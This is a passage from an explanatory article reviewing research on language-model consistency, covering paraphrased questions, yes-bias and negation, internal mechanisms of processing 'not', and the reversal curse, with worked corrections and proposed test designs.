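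### Models that reason first

Only the six Qwen-3 models also ran in a mode where they write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Reasoning made them more accurate and consistent on average across the four benchmarks. The largest model's mismatch rate fell from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA.

On SimpleQA, the mismatch rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5% with reasoning. Four of the six models became less consistent, and the smallest went from 9.1% to 28.4%, the highest mismatch rate that Faghih and colleagues report for any model. One likely explanation is that a model can work out a sum from any wording, but can't work out an obscure date that it never learned. With reasoning, the smallest model also declined only 38% of questions instead of 90%, and nearly all its extra answers were wrong. So reasoning seems to help when the answer can be derived, but otherwise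 it can lead a model that consistently said "I don't know" to guess differently each time.

### The same fact in a longer answer

Users often want several facts at once. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 fairly small models (1 to 12 billion weights) for 3,000 facts on 600 Wikipedia topics. They asked for each fact once on its own and once in a longer question covering five facts on the same topic. For the Punic Wars, one short question asked when the first war took place, and the long question asked for that date along with the length of the wars, the two powers involved, the famous Carthaginian general and the animals he took to Italy.

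For nearly every model, the two answers were either both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of the facts. Much of this agreement could arise by chance. A model that was right 40% of the time in each format would match on 52% of the facts (0.4² + 0.6²) even if its successes in the two formats were unrelated. Every model was also wrong in both formats more often than it was right in both, and ul Islam and colleagues counted two wrong answers as a match even if they differed.

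When the formats disagreed, the short answer was usually the right one. Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily with position, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Ul Islam and colleagues attribute the fall to having to handle several requests at once. That is plausible, but the fifth question about a topic may also be harder than the first, and ruling this out would require comparing accuracy on the same fifth facts when asked alone. They also found that an answer was more likely to be right after a run of right answers, with accuracy reaching 57% after four in a row. Some of that increase must come from the topics, since a model that knows four facts about the Punic Wars probably knows a fifth.

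A failure in a long answer is weaker evidence against belief than a failure on a paraphrase, because the paraphrase test changes little besides the wording. In the long answers, the scoring counted a fact as wrong if the model left it out, even though an omission doesn't contradict anything. The model also writes the fifth answer with the first four in its context window, so an early mistake can affect the later ones.

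### Unreliable retrieval or lucky guesses

Models often answer a question correctly in at least one paraphrase after failing the original wording. GPT-4.1 did so for 20.4% of the SimpleQA questions it had failed and 44.8% of those on TruthfulQA. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is present and the model can't reliably retrieve it. If they are right, many paraphrase failures are failures of recall, and a model could believe an answer and still fail to recall it. But the model may also have guessed several times and been right once by chance.

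Faghih and colleagues argue that luck is very unlikely because there are so many possible answers. Asked for the capital of France, a model that knew only that the answer was a city would have thousands to choose from. This holds if the model knows nothing else. But a model that knows someone was a French chemist of the 1920s can guess from a short list of prizes or universities, and every paraphrase gives it another try. If it picks afresh each time from k equally plausible answers, its chance of being right at least once in n wordings is

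P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ

If a model guesses at random from a thousand candidate answers, the chance that it gives a particular one at least once across eight wordings is under 1%. With 35 candidates the chance is 21%, about the rate GPT-4.1 achieved on SimpleQA. TruthfulQA questions may have even fewer candidates, since many of them in effect ask whether a popular belief is true.

The argument from improbability is much stronger for mathematics. GPT-4.1 failed 58 GSM8K problems in their original wording but solved 28 of them in at least one other wording. It is very unlikely to have guessed the answers to that many multi-step word problems, so it could evidently do many of these problems and had made mistakes on the original wording.

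ParaRel's results for facts don't favour the retrieval explanation in the cases where the two explanations compete, which are the facts a model gets right in only some wordings. BERT-large gave matching answers on 65.2% of pairs for facts that it got right in at least one wording, and on 48.1% for facts that it never got right. Elazar and colleagues conclude that models are more consistent when they have the knowledge. However, the first group includes the facts that BERT-large got right in every wording, where agreement is 100% by definition. Without them, agreement is roughly 37%. Mixed results always lower agreement, so this lower figure doesn't show that BERT-large was guessing.

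Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden knowledge by telling models to paraphrase each question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers on part of SimpleQA. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, which looks like more guessing. GPT-4.1 improved slightly on the same measure, from 44% to 45%.

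A better test would be to take the questions that a model answered correctly in exactly one of eight wordings, and ask each one in eight new wordings that don't closely resemble the successful one. A model guessing among 35 candidates would be right about 3% of the time on the new wordings, regardless of its earlier success. A model that had stored the answer but could retrieve it only from some wordings might be right 20% or 30% of the time.

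A model may repeat an answer only because it is a popular guess, so the test also needs a measure of how often answers recur by chance. One option is to take the wrong answers that the model gave exactly once and check how often they recur under further paraphrases. If right answers recur much more often than these do, the model has some knowledge of the truth. If both recur equally often, the earlier right answers were probably luck. An intermediate result would suggest partial knowledge, which makes the right answer more likely but not certain.

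### Which failures count most against belief

Suppose a tester asks a model who the first woman in space was, 20 times in each of two wordings. It answers "Valentina Tereshkova" 19 times to the first wording and "Sally Ride" 19 times to the second. Only one woman can have been first, so a consistent set of beliefs can't give each of them a probability of 95%. Whichever name we take as the model's belief, someone who believed it would have confidently rejected the other. We could say that the model has two beliefs and that the wording determines which one it expresses, but then we can no longer say that it simply believes its answer.

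Now suppose the model answers "Valentina Tereshkova" to the first wording and "I'm not sure" to the second. The same degree of confidence can explain both answers. If the model is about 60% confident and gives a name only when its confidence is high enough, a more formal wording might make it just cautious enough to decline. Forgetting would also explain the difference, since people often fail to recall a name they gave correctly an hour earlier. Neither explanation requires the model to have changed its mind or to lack the belief.

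When a model switches between a right and a wrong name, the switch can fit either example, depending on how confident the model was each time. Survey researchers know that people's answers also shift with the wording, although Elazar and colleagues call contradictory predictions "a type of error that humans rarely make". People's answers shift particularly when they have no firm opinion, and a model that barely prefers one name to another has no firm opinion either.

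Published mismatch rates don't show how many inconsistent answers the model gave confidently. Faghih and colleagues recorded one answer per wording with sampling turned off, which, as Messing objects, hides the model's uncertainty. The problem is worse in ParaRel. BERT-large had to name a company as the creator of Apple's iCloud in every wording, and the consistency score counts only the top answer, whether its probability was 90% or 9%. The model named Microsoft, Google and Sony in three wordings, and these answers may have been guesses even though they look like a clear contradiction.

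## Answers to negated questions

Testers can negate a question in two ways, and researchers often report both as tests of negation. One is to negate a yes/no question, as in "Is it true that Madrid is not the capital of Spain?" A model that answers "yes" both to this and to "Is Madrid the capital of Spain?" has contradicted itself. The other is to ask for something that doesn't fit a description, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid is a correct answer. A model that answers "Madrid" is wrong, but it may have misread the question rather than denied that Madrid is the capital.

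A tester who asks a yes/no question and its negation has to allow for the model's tendency to answer "yes" and check what it means by "yes". If the model gives the same answer to "what is" and "what is not" questions, the tester has to find out why.

### Correcting for yes-bias

Suppose a model says "yes" to a claim P 90% of the time and "yes" to its negation, not-P, 60% of the time. Without any bias, the two figures should sum to 100%. The simplest correction assumes that the model has an underlying probability t of affirming P, and that yes-bias adds the same amount b to its probability of saying "yes" to either question:

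"yes" to P = t + b = 0.9

"yes" to not-P = (1 − t) + b = 0.6

Adding the two lines gives 1 + 2b = 1.5, so b = 0.25. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2t − 1 = 0.3, so t = 0.65. The model leans towards P, but much less strongly than its 90% suggested. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) uses the same formulas to separate a model's moral judgements from its preference for "yes" or "no".

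The corrected value t can be misleading when the bias or the underlying probability is extreme. A model that always says "yes" gets b = 0.5 and t = 0.5, the same t as an unbiased model that is undecided, although its answers give no information about its view of P. A bias of 0.25 also can't simply add to an underlying probability of 0.95, because the sum would exceed 1.

Bias may not be additive. The table shows what the same two answers, 0.9 and 0.6, imply under different assumptions.

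| What the bias does | Corrected value for P |
|---|---|
| Adds the same amount to both probabilities | 0.65 |
| Multiplies the odds of "yes" by the same factor | 0.71 |
| Makes the model say "yes" automatically half the time | 0.80 |
| Adds 0.4 for P but only 0.1 for not-P | 0.50 |

If the bias works the same way on both questions, the model favours whichever claim gets more "yes" answers, and only the strength of the preference is uncertain. If the bias differs between the questions, the direction is uncertain too. The simple correction is then off by half the difference between the two biases. In the last row, that error is large enough to account for the whole preference for P.

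### Yes/no pairs in recent models

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 short reasoning problems. In one problem, the premise is that Savir is probably going to be at the party, and the question is either "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" or "Is it false that Savir might be at the party?" The right answer is "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Other problems test an invalid inference, such as from "might" to "probably", and the right answers are reversed.

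Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one for questions whose right answer is "yes" and one for questions whose right answer is "no". A model that always answers "yes" gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 0. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance. Most tended to give the same answer regardless of the question's logic, though which answer they favoured varied by model.

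A model that ignored negation would also score badly, because most of the inferences are valid and it would say "yes" to the negated questions too. Hasan and colleagues reply that the preference for one answer also appears without the negated questions. They tested mostly open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), with a few commercial models for reference. The problems also test reasoning with words like "probably", so a model could fail them and still answer consistently about capitals. Hasan and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-5 gave coherent numerical probabilities when asked for them in one fixed format.

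Hasan and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points depending on how a question worded the negation, for example as "incorrect" or "not correct". They describe these questions as semantically identical, but many people would hear "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" as an invitation to agree, and the paper notes this problem in a similar question. Some of the gap may therefore come from ambiguity. Either way, a tester correcting for bias can't assume that a model leans toward "yes" as much on a negated question as on the original.

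Huang and colleagues tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, in six languages. They used up to 105 short stories, most about possible wrongdoing, and asked two opposite questions about each, using pairs such as "wrong" and "right" or "oppose" and "support". The models were biased towards "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language. The bias averaged −0.11, which means the "yes" rates for the two questions added up to about 78% instead of 100%.

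Some of that shortfall may reflect the models' actual views. "Right" is the opposite of "wrong" but not its negation, so someone can consistently say that a trivial act was neither. The questions also concern moral judgement, on which a model may have less settled views than on capital cities. The size of the bias depended heavily on the combination of model and language, so a tester has to measure it for each one.

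### What "yes" means after a negative question

An English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no". "Yes" may mean "yes, I don't agree" or "yes, I do agree". In Japanese, the usual word for "yes" after a neutral negative question confirms the negative statement.

To see which meaning models use, Huang and colleagues told them to start with "yes" or "no" and write a full sentence. They then interpreted each reply in two ways. The first used a fixed rule that "yes" affirms the word in the question, so "yes" to "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" meant that it was wrong. The second used a language model to judge what the whole sentence asserted. The two interpretations disagreed on 3.3% of replies to ordinary questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

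An English "yes" fitted the fixed rule 99% of the time after "Don't you think…?" but only 22% of the time after "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?". After those two questions, "yes" usually introduced a sentence like "I do not agree". A tester who counted only the opening word would record many contradictions that the models' sentences don't contain. The verdicts in those sentences were stable, correlating at 0.94 across the stories with the verdicts in replies whose opening was unrestricted.

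A "yes" to "Isn't Madrid the capital of Spain?" is ambiguous, so to test a model fairly, a tester has to avoid such questions or read the whole answer. "Is it true that Madrid is not the capital of Spain?" is clumsier, but a "yes" to it should be much less ambiguous. The tester can also ask for a complete sentence, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and ignore any "yes" before it.

### When the answer changes but the judgement may not

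A model might also assess a claim the same way under both questions but fail to turn that assessment into the right word. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, using open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Each model answered a question, then judged its own answer when asked either "Is the proposed answer correct?" or "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

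They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their figures give the models' verdicts an AUROC of about 0.79 on the ordinary question but only 0.665 on the negated one. A constant preference for "yes" can't explain the fall, because it would raise every answer's score equally and leave their order unchanged. The models must have had a further difficulty with negation.

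Jang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network just before it answers, to tell right answers from wrong ones under the ordinary question. The classifier scored 0.815 there but only 0.650 under the negated question, so at first sight the model's internal assessment had got worse too.

To find out, they gave the model different instructions for judging the same answer and recorded how its hidden state changed. The changes followed a few recurring patterns, typically about eight. When they removed these patterns from the classifier, its score under the negated question rose to 0.802, almost as high as under the ordinary one. The data used to find the patterns didn't include the negated question about correctness, so they hadn't simply fitted the classifier to this case.

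Jang and colleagues also trained the classifier on each model's own verdicts for the ordinary question, then applied it when the question was negated. Where the two verdicts contradicted each other, the classifier still predicted the ordinary verdict, with an AUROC of 0.953. The hidden state still contained the model's original assessment when its answer expressed the opposite.

If this is right, two incompatible answers don't always mean two incompatible judgements. But the argument has a gap, because a classifier can find information that the network holds but doesn't use. Jang and colleagues say they have shown a separation in the hidden state and have not explained the computation. They repeated the test on models of up to 32 billion weights, which are small compared with the leading chatbots.

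### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Early tests of negated prompts used fill-in-the-blank models such as BERT. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze reported in 2020 that these models hardly distinguished "Birds can ___" from "Birds cannot ___", and might complete both with "fly". Later studies found that some of these models responded to negation if the sentence gave enough context.

Completing a sentence differs slightly from answering a question. The completed sentence "Birds cannot fly" contradicts "Birds can fly", whereas the one-word answer "Madrid" doesn't show what the model took the question to be. Even so, a model may complete "Birds cannot" with "fly" only because the word so often follows "birds". *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* tested newer pretrained models on pairs like "A computer is an ___" and "A computer is not an ___", where a word such as "airplane"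 should fit exactly one of the two. The models did better than chance on only 15.9% to 23.1% of the examples. A low probability for "airplane" after "is not an" may only reflect the thousands of other words that would fit there, so the scoring tries to adjust for how many words seem plausible at that point.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, ran a much larger test on chat models. They took questions from six existing datasets and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", which gave 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions after filtering. The questions from PopQA and RippleEdits are about real facts, those from PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning about invented people, and those from GQA and PTR are about pictures. Yoon and colleagues used half of the pairs for the final test and gave each model the two questions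 in a pair separately.

The table shows how often a model changed its answer when the question was negated, as a percentage of the original questions it answered correctly.

| Model | PopQA | RippleEdits | PhantomWiki | SynthWorlds | GQA | PTR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.8 | 14.1 | 66.4 | 35.0 | 46.3 | 31.8 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.1 | 31.1 | 50.4 | 42.3 | 58.3 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
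| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 44.8 | 70.1 | 42.9 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.4 | 52.5 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 55.2 | 66.2 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 13.5 | 26.8 | 32.2 | – | – | 28.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 56.2 | 32.0 | 65.3 | 30.5 | – | – | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3 | 43.6 | 39.1 | 31.6 | 61.4 | 57.1 | 48.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.3 | 51.0 | 67.0 | 34.9 | 73.7 | 68.6 | 60.3 |

Even the best model repeated its original answer more than a third of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so just over half the time. When the models changed their answers, the new answer was of the right type, such as another city, 87.2% to 97.8% of the time on average.

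PopQA and RippleEdits matter most for a test of belief, because the model has to answer from what it has learned, whereas the other sets supply the relevant text or picture. RippleEdits uses sentences to complete, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". A model that has just correctly called Chiesa a footballer makes a false statement if it repeats that answer here. All eight models repeated themselves more often on RippleEdits than on PopQA. This may be only because a half-finished sentence triggers a familiar ending more easily than a question does, rather than because the models believe their RippleEdits answers less.

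GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models under test, also judged the answers. This seems to have done little harm, since its labels agreed with those of human checkers 96% of the time on a sample of Gemma's answers. The description of the evaluation doesn't include the reasoning setting for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. This matters because a model that first writes out what is being asked is much more likely to notice the "not". The results therefore don't show how often a current chatbot would make this mistake when it reasons before answering.

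### Why a confident model repeats itself

Yoon and colleagues found that, across the six open models, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer under negation, although the strength of the pattern varied from model to model. Knowledge should have the opposite effect, since knowing that Madrid is the capital of Spain should help a model avoid "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital.

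This counts against the idea that the model really doubts that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Doubt should produce the most contradictions where the model is least sure. Yoon and colleagues instead observed the most repetitions where the model is most sure, which is what a strong association between "capital of Spain" and "Madrid" would produce.

Models also favoured certain answers to negated questions. A model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of a country should do well on Spain and badly on France. Yoon and colleagues found that models were more likely to give the same answer to a question and its negation when the right answer to the original question was also the answer they gave most often to negated questions. This held in 42 of 44 combinations of model and question set. A person can also have a favourite wrong answer, but anyone who uses their knowledge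 to rule answers out should drop "Paris" when the question is about France.

The wording of negated questions may cause some of the errors. People seldom ask what is not the capital of a country, and a reader could think the "not" is a mistake or a trick. Yoon and colleagues removed ungrammatical and ambiguous questions but deliberately kept unnatural ones. "Never" caused particular trouble, because "What is never the capital of India?" seems to cover all of history. Three of the researchers checked 240 questions to see whether the negation applied to the whole original claim, and all three agreed on only 77% of them.

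A tester could check for misreading by asking the model, in separate conversations, to restate the negated question and to say whether Madrid is the capital of Spain. If the model says Madrid is the capital but drops the "not" when restating the question, it has misread the question. If it restates the question correctly and says Madrid is the capital, but still answers "Madrid" to the negated question, it has failed to apply something it accepts. The model would have contradicted itself about the fact only if it also denied that Madrid was the capital when asked directly.

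### How a model processes "not"

Yoon and colleagues also looked inside open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, to see what a "not" changes. A network processes text in a series of layers, and within each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers copied parts of the calculation between a question and its negated version, and checked whether the answer moved with them. They studied cases where the model had successfully changed its answer:

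1. In the early layers, the information from "not" passes mainly to the words that say what sort of answer is wanted, such as "the capital of".
2. In the middle layers, it reaches the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The change it makes there is much the same for every question, so it seems to work as a general signal for negation and doesn't yet pick out an alternative.
3. Attention heads that retrieve the original answer then take less information from "Spain", which weakens "Madrid".
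4. Other heads take more information from "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities.
5. Certain neurons (single units in the network) shift the preference towards a particular alternative, such as "Paris". They tend to favour the same candidates even when the original answers differ.

When Yoon and colleagues subtracted the general signal in step 2, Gemma went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the signal helps cause the change in Gemma. The evidence from other models is more mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the subtraction had no clear effect at the first layer they report, but at an earlier layer it moved the model about a fifth of the way back towards its original preference. In Qwen3.5 9B, the effect was small at both layers.

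The neurons in step 5 also do more to weaken the original answer than to strengthen the alternative. When the researchers doubled the change that negation made in these neurons, the probability of the original answer fell sharply, but that of the alternative also fell slightly. The model may therefore answer "Paris" mostly because "Madrid" has become less likely.

The same steps occur more weakly when the model fails. One head that retrieves the answer normally gives about 37% of its attention to words like "Spain". Under negation, this fell to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17.2% when it repeated its original answer. So the "not" still affects the model in the failed cases, but too weakly to overcome a strongly learned answer, and "misreading" describes the failure only loosely.

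In failed cases, removing what the retrieval heads took from "Spain" changed only about 5% of the repeated answers, while doubling the effect of the neurons changed 41%. Doing both still left more than half of the failures, so the account is incomplete.

Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 12B to make larger shifts under negation when its original answer was more confident. On PopQA, the rate of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6%, while accuracy on the ordinary questions barely changed (21.9% to 22.1%). Training on the PopQA questions also raised the rate on the other five sets, from 46.9% to 85.0%. The model's factual knowledge was evidently good enough to support the right answers, and the problem was how it handled negation.

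### A competing shortcut

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion earlier, using simpler prompts, in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They gave six open models sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___" and compared the scores of two possible endings, such as "frog" and "mammal". The models preferred the right ending 92% to 97% of the time without negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time with it. Choosing at random would give 50%.

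Yet adding "not" moved the models' preferences in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs. For example, a model might assign "frog" 20 times the probability of "mammal" in the positive sentence and twice the probability in the negative one. It has responded strongly to the negation but still gives the wrong answer. A tester who sees only the answers can't distinguish this model from one that ignores "not".

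Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention heads in the later layers that promote words associated with the prompt, regardless of the "not". When they switched off attention to the other words from a late layer onwards, accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. These are the best results from trying every layer, so they probably overstate the accuracy achievable on new prompts.

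The two studies describe successful negation differently. Yoon and colleagues emphasize that the model suppresses the original answer and favours a substitute. Zhou and colleagues found that the two models they examined most closely mainly build a new representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" means something like "solid or liquid", and rely less on suppression.

The choice of prompts may explain much of this difference. A network can learn to associate "not gas" with the couple of alternatives that remain, but "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world, with no obvious concept for the network to form. In both studies, the models register the "not", but a strong association with the original answer can override it.

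### How people process "not"

Yoon and colleagues contrast their models with people. Drawing on psychology experiments, they suggest that people first call up the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude. The experiments also show that people find negation hard.

In 1983, Ira Fischler and colleagues recorded brain activity in people reading statements such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird". The brain produces a characteristic response to a word that doesn't fit what came before. Here the response depended on whether the two nouns went together, and "not" made little difference. "A robin is not a tree" is true, but "tree" still produced the response, while "bird" in the false "A robin is not a bird" did not. To judge the statements correctly, the readers had to take account of the "not" later.

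Ruth Mayo, Yaacov Schul and Eugene Burnstein (2004) studied how people understand negated descriptions of character. When a word has a ready opposite, people can replace the negation with it, so "not tidy" becomes "messy". When it has none, as with "not adventurous", they tend to keep the original idea in mind and mark it as false. If they forget the mark, they may later remember the person as adventurous. This resembles the contrast between "not gas", where a model can build an alternative, and "not the capital of Spain", where it has to suppress an answer.

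Context can make negation much easier to understand. Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg (2008) found that readers' brains responded immediately to the truth of a negated sentence if there was some point in saying it. For example, people might think scuba-diving is very dangerous, so there is a point in saying that it isn't with the proper equipment. There is little point in saying that bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous, and the early brain response to sentences like that did not distinguish true from false. Fischler's statements about robins were also odd things to say, which may be why his readers were slow to take in the "not".

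None of these experiments asked people what is not the capital of Spain, so they can't show how often people would answer "Madrid". They mostly tested how people understand statements, whereas the models had to produce answers. People in a hurry would probably make the same slip sometimes. We would not conclude that they had no belief about the capital, especially if they corrected themselves as soon as someone pointed out the "not". If a model kept answering "Madrid" after the same hint, the error would be harder to explain as a slip.

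Nieuwland and Kuperberg's result also suggests a better way to ask a model a negated question. A tester could say, "I'm writing a quiz question about the capital of Spain and need one wrong answer to go with the right one." This gives the model an ordinary reason to name a city other than Madrid. A model that suggests Barcelona here, but answers "Madrid" to the bare negated question, can use what it knows to rule out an answer and has trouble only with the unusual wording. If it offers "Madrid" as the wrong answer here too, unusual wording can't explain the mistake.

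## The reversal curse

A language model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may still fail to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used this example when they named the problem in *The Reversal Curse*. A model shows the reversal curse if it is trained on "A is B" but cannot produce A when asked about B. The reversed question contains no "not" for the model to miss, so this failure needs a different explanation from the one for negated questions.

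### Invented celebrities

Tereshkova would be a poor test case, because a model's training text probably describes her in both orders. Berglund and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, then paired them at random. Thirty facts always gave the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"). Another 30 always gave the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept its original order.

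They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and tested it with prompts worded in ways it had not seen. The table shows how often the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. None of the variations tested raised the reversed scores, including other training settings, other models, and a larger set of 100 facts with 100 paraphrases each. The same thing happened with instructions. Llama-1 models trained on rules of the form "Answer this question with that answer" followed them more than 80% of the time, but less than 7% of the time when the rules put the answer before the question.

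A model could score zero and still have partly learned the reversed fact, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no statistically significant difference in any of 12 trained copies of GPT-3, which came in four sizes. The right name had a slightly lower average in 11 of the 12, but these aren't independent tests because all the copies learned the same 30 facts. A model that believed the fact but was too unsure to give the name should still have given the right name a higher probability than a random one.

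### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the reversal curse in facts that GPT-4 had learned in its ordinary training. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could name the parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they then asked it to name a child of each parent, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The second test included only pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the first, so the like-for-like comparison is 100% against 33%.

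Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they don't know what was in GPT-4's training data. More texts probably go from the celebrity to the parent than from the parent to the celebrity, but they couldn't check. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals. To allow for this, they tested Llama-1 models that had no such training, and these too were much better at naming the parent than the celebrity. Small changes to the prompt might also have improved GPT-4's score.

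In the best-known example, GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reprints a version in which GPT-4, when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, replied "I'm sorry, I don't have that information", which does not deny that Cruise is her son.

### Reversing a fact in the context window

The reversal curse concerns facts that a model has to recall from its weights. When Berglund and colleagues put the statement about an invented celebrity in the prompt, along with three worked examples, every size of GPT-3 could reverse it, nearly always with 100% accuracy. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) found 1% accuracy on reversed questions after fine-tuning and 100% when the prompt contained the facts. Much weaker models can fail even when the statement is in the prompt. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025),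 GPT-2 strongly preferred the wrong name when it had to reverse a father–son statement it had just read.

So a capable model evidently understands that "A is B" implies "B is A". In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this understanding from the effect of name order. They trained small models from scratch on invented families. After reading that X is the father of Y, a model had to answer "Who is the son of X?" This question uses the inverse relation, "son", but keeps the names in the same order as the training sentence, giving X and asking for Y. Under the best training conditions, the models got more than 95% of these questions right. Accuracy dropped substantially when the question gave Y and asked for X.

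A model could pass the first test by producing whichever name goes with X, without knowing what "son" means. Zhu and colleagues got better evidence that models learn the relation by testing them on families that appear only in the prompt. Models trained on enough examples completed "A is the father of B. B is the son of" correctly nearly every time. Models trained on too few scored close to zero, although they could score above 95% on the first test.

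### Why training strengthens only one direction

During training, a model that reads "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" has to predict the title from the name. It never has to predict the name from the title, because the name comes first. Berglund and colleagues suggest that each adjustment to the weights therefore improves the prediction of the title without preparing the model to name the composer when it is later given the title.

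Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, prove this for a very simple network. Let s(A → B) be how strongly the word A supports B as the next word. When the network reads A followed by B, training changes these strengths in proportion to the following amounts:

s(A → B) rises by 1 − P(B given A)

s(A → C) falls by P(C given A), for every other word C

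s(B → anything) does not change

If all the strengths start at zero, P(B given A) approaches 1 with enough training, while P(A given B) stays at its initial value of one divided by the number of words in the vocabulary, which is 0.002% for a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

The proof covers a one-layer network and two-word sentences. In a real model, learning about A could in principle also change how the network represents B. But GPT-3 assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one, which is what we would expect from the simple network.

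### Recall and recognition

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. They tested the models with open questions, which require a model to produce the answer itself, and also with four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for LLaMA3-8B. For open questions, the score is the share of the right answer's words that appeared in the response.

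| Order in training | Question | Open | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Gives the name, asks for the description | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Gives the description, asks for the name (reversed) | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Gives the description, asks for the name | 86.1% | 31.4% |
| Description first | Gives the name, asks for the description (reversed) | 4.9% | 28.1% |

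In the second row, the model almost never produced the name from the description, but it picked the right name out of four more than three-quarters of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model has learned that the name and the description belong to the same person, but has trouble recalling facts backwards.

The third row is stranger, because the model could usually name the person without help, yet did little better than guessing when the prompt included the right name. To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked several of the models to state the most relevant fact they knew before choosing an answer. The recalled fact nearly always had a name as its subject. For questions about real celebrities, this happened at least 90% of the time.

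This habit can explain both results. A model trained name-first can recall the description that follows each of the four names and choose the name whose description fits, so it answers the reversed question without recalling anything backwards. A model trained description-first can't do this, because going from the name "Uriah Hawthorne" to what he composed is itself a reversal.

The models fell to near chance on the description-first facts, even though names and descriptions appeared together just as often in those facts. This is evidence against explaining the second row by saying that the model picks whichever name appeared most often alongside the description in training. Training for longer didn't help with the description-first facts, and adding sample multiple-choice questions helped only with the people in the samples.

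### Newer models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. No comparable test of models released since then appears to exist. A direct question gives the item that comes first in the Wikipedia text and asks for the second, and a reversed question does the opposite. If the text says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question asks where they played it and the reversed one asks which band first played there.

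The models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. The gap disappeared on multiple-choice versions, as it had in the name-first condition of Lin and colleagues' experiment. Letting the models reason before answering helped most on hard cases, such as reversed questions and obscure facts.

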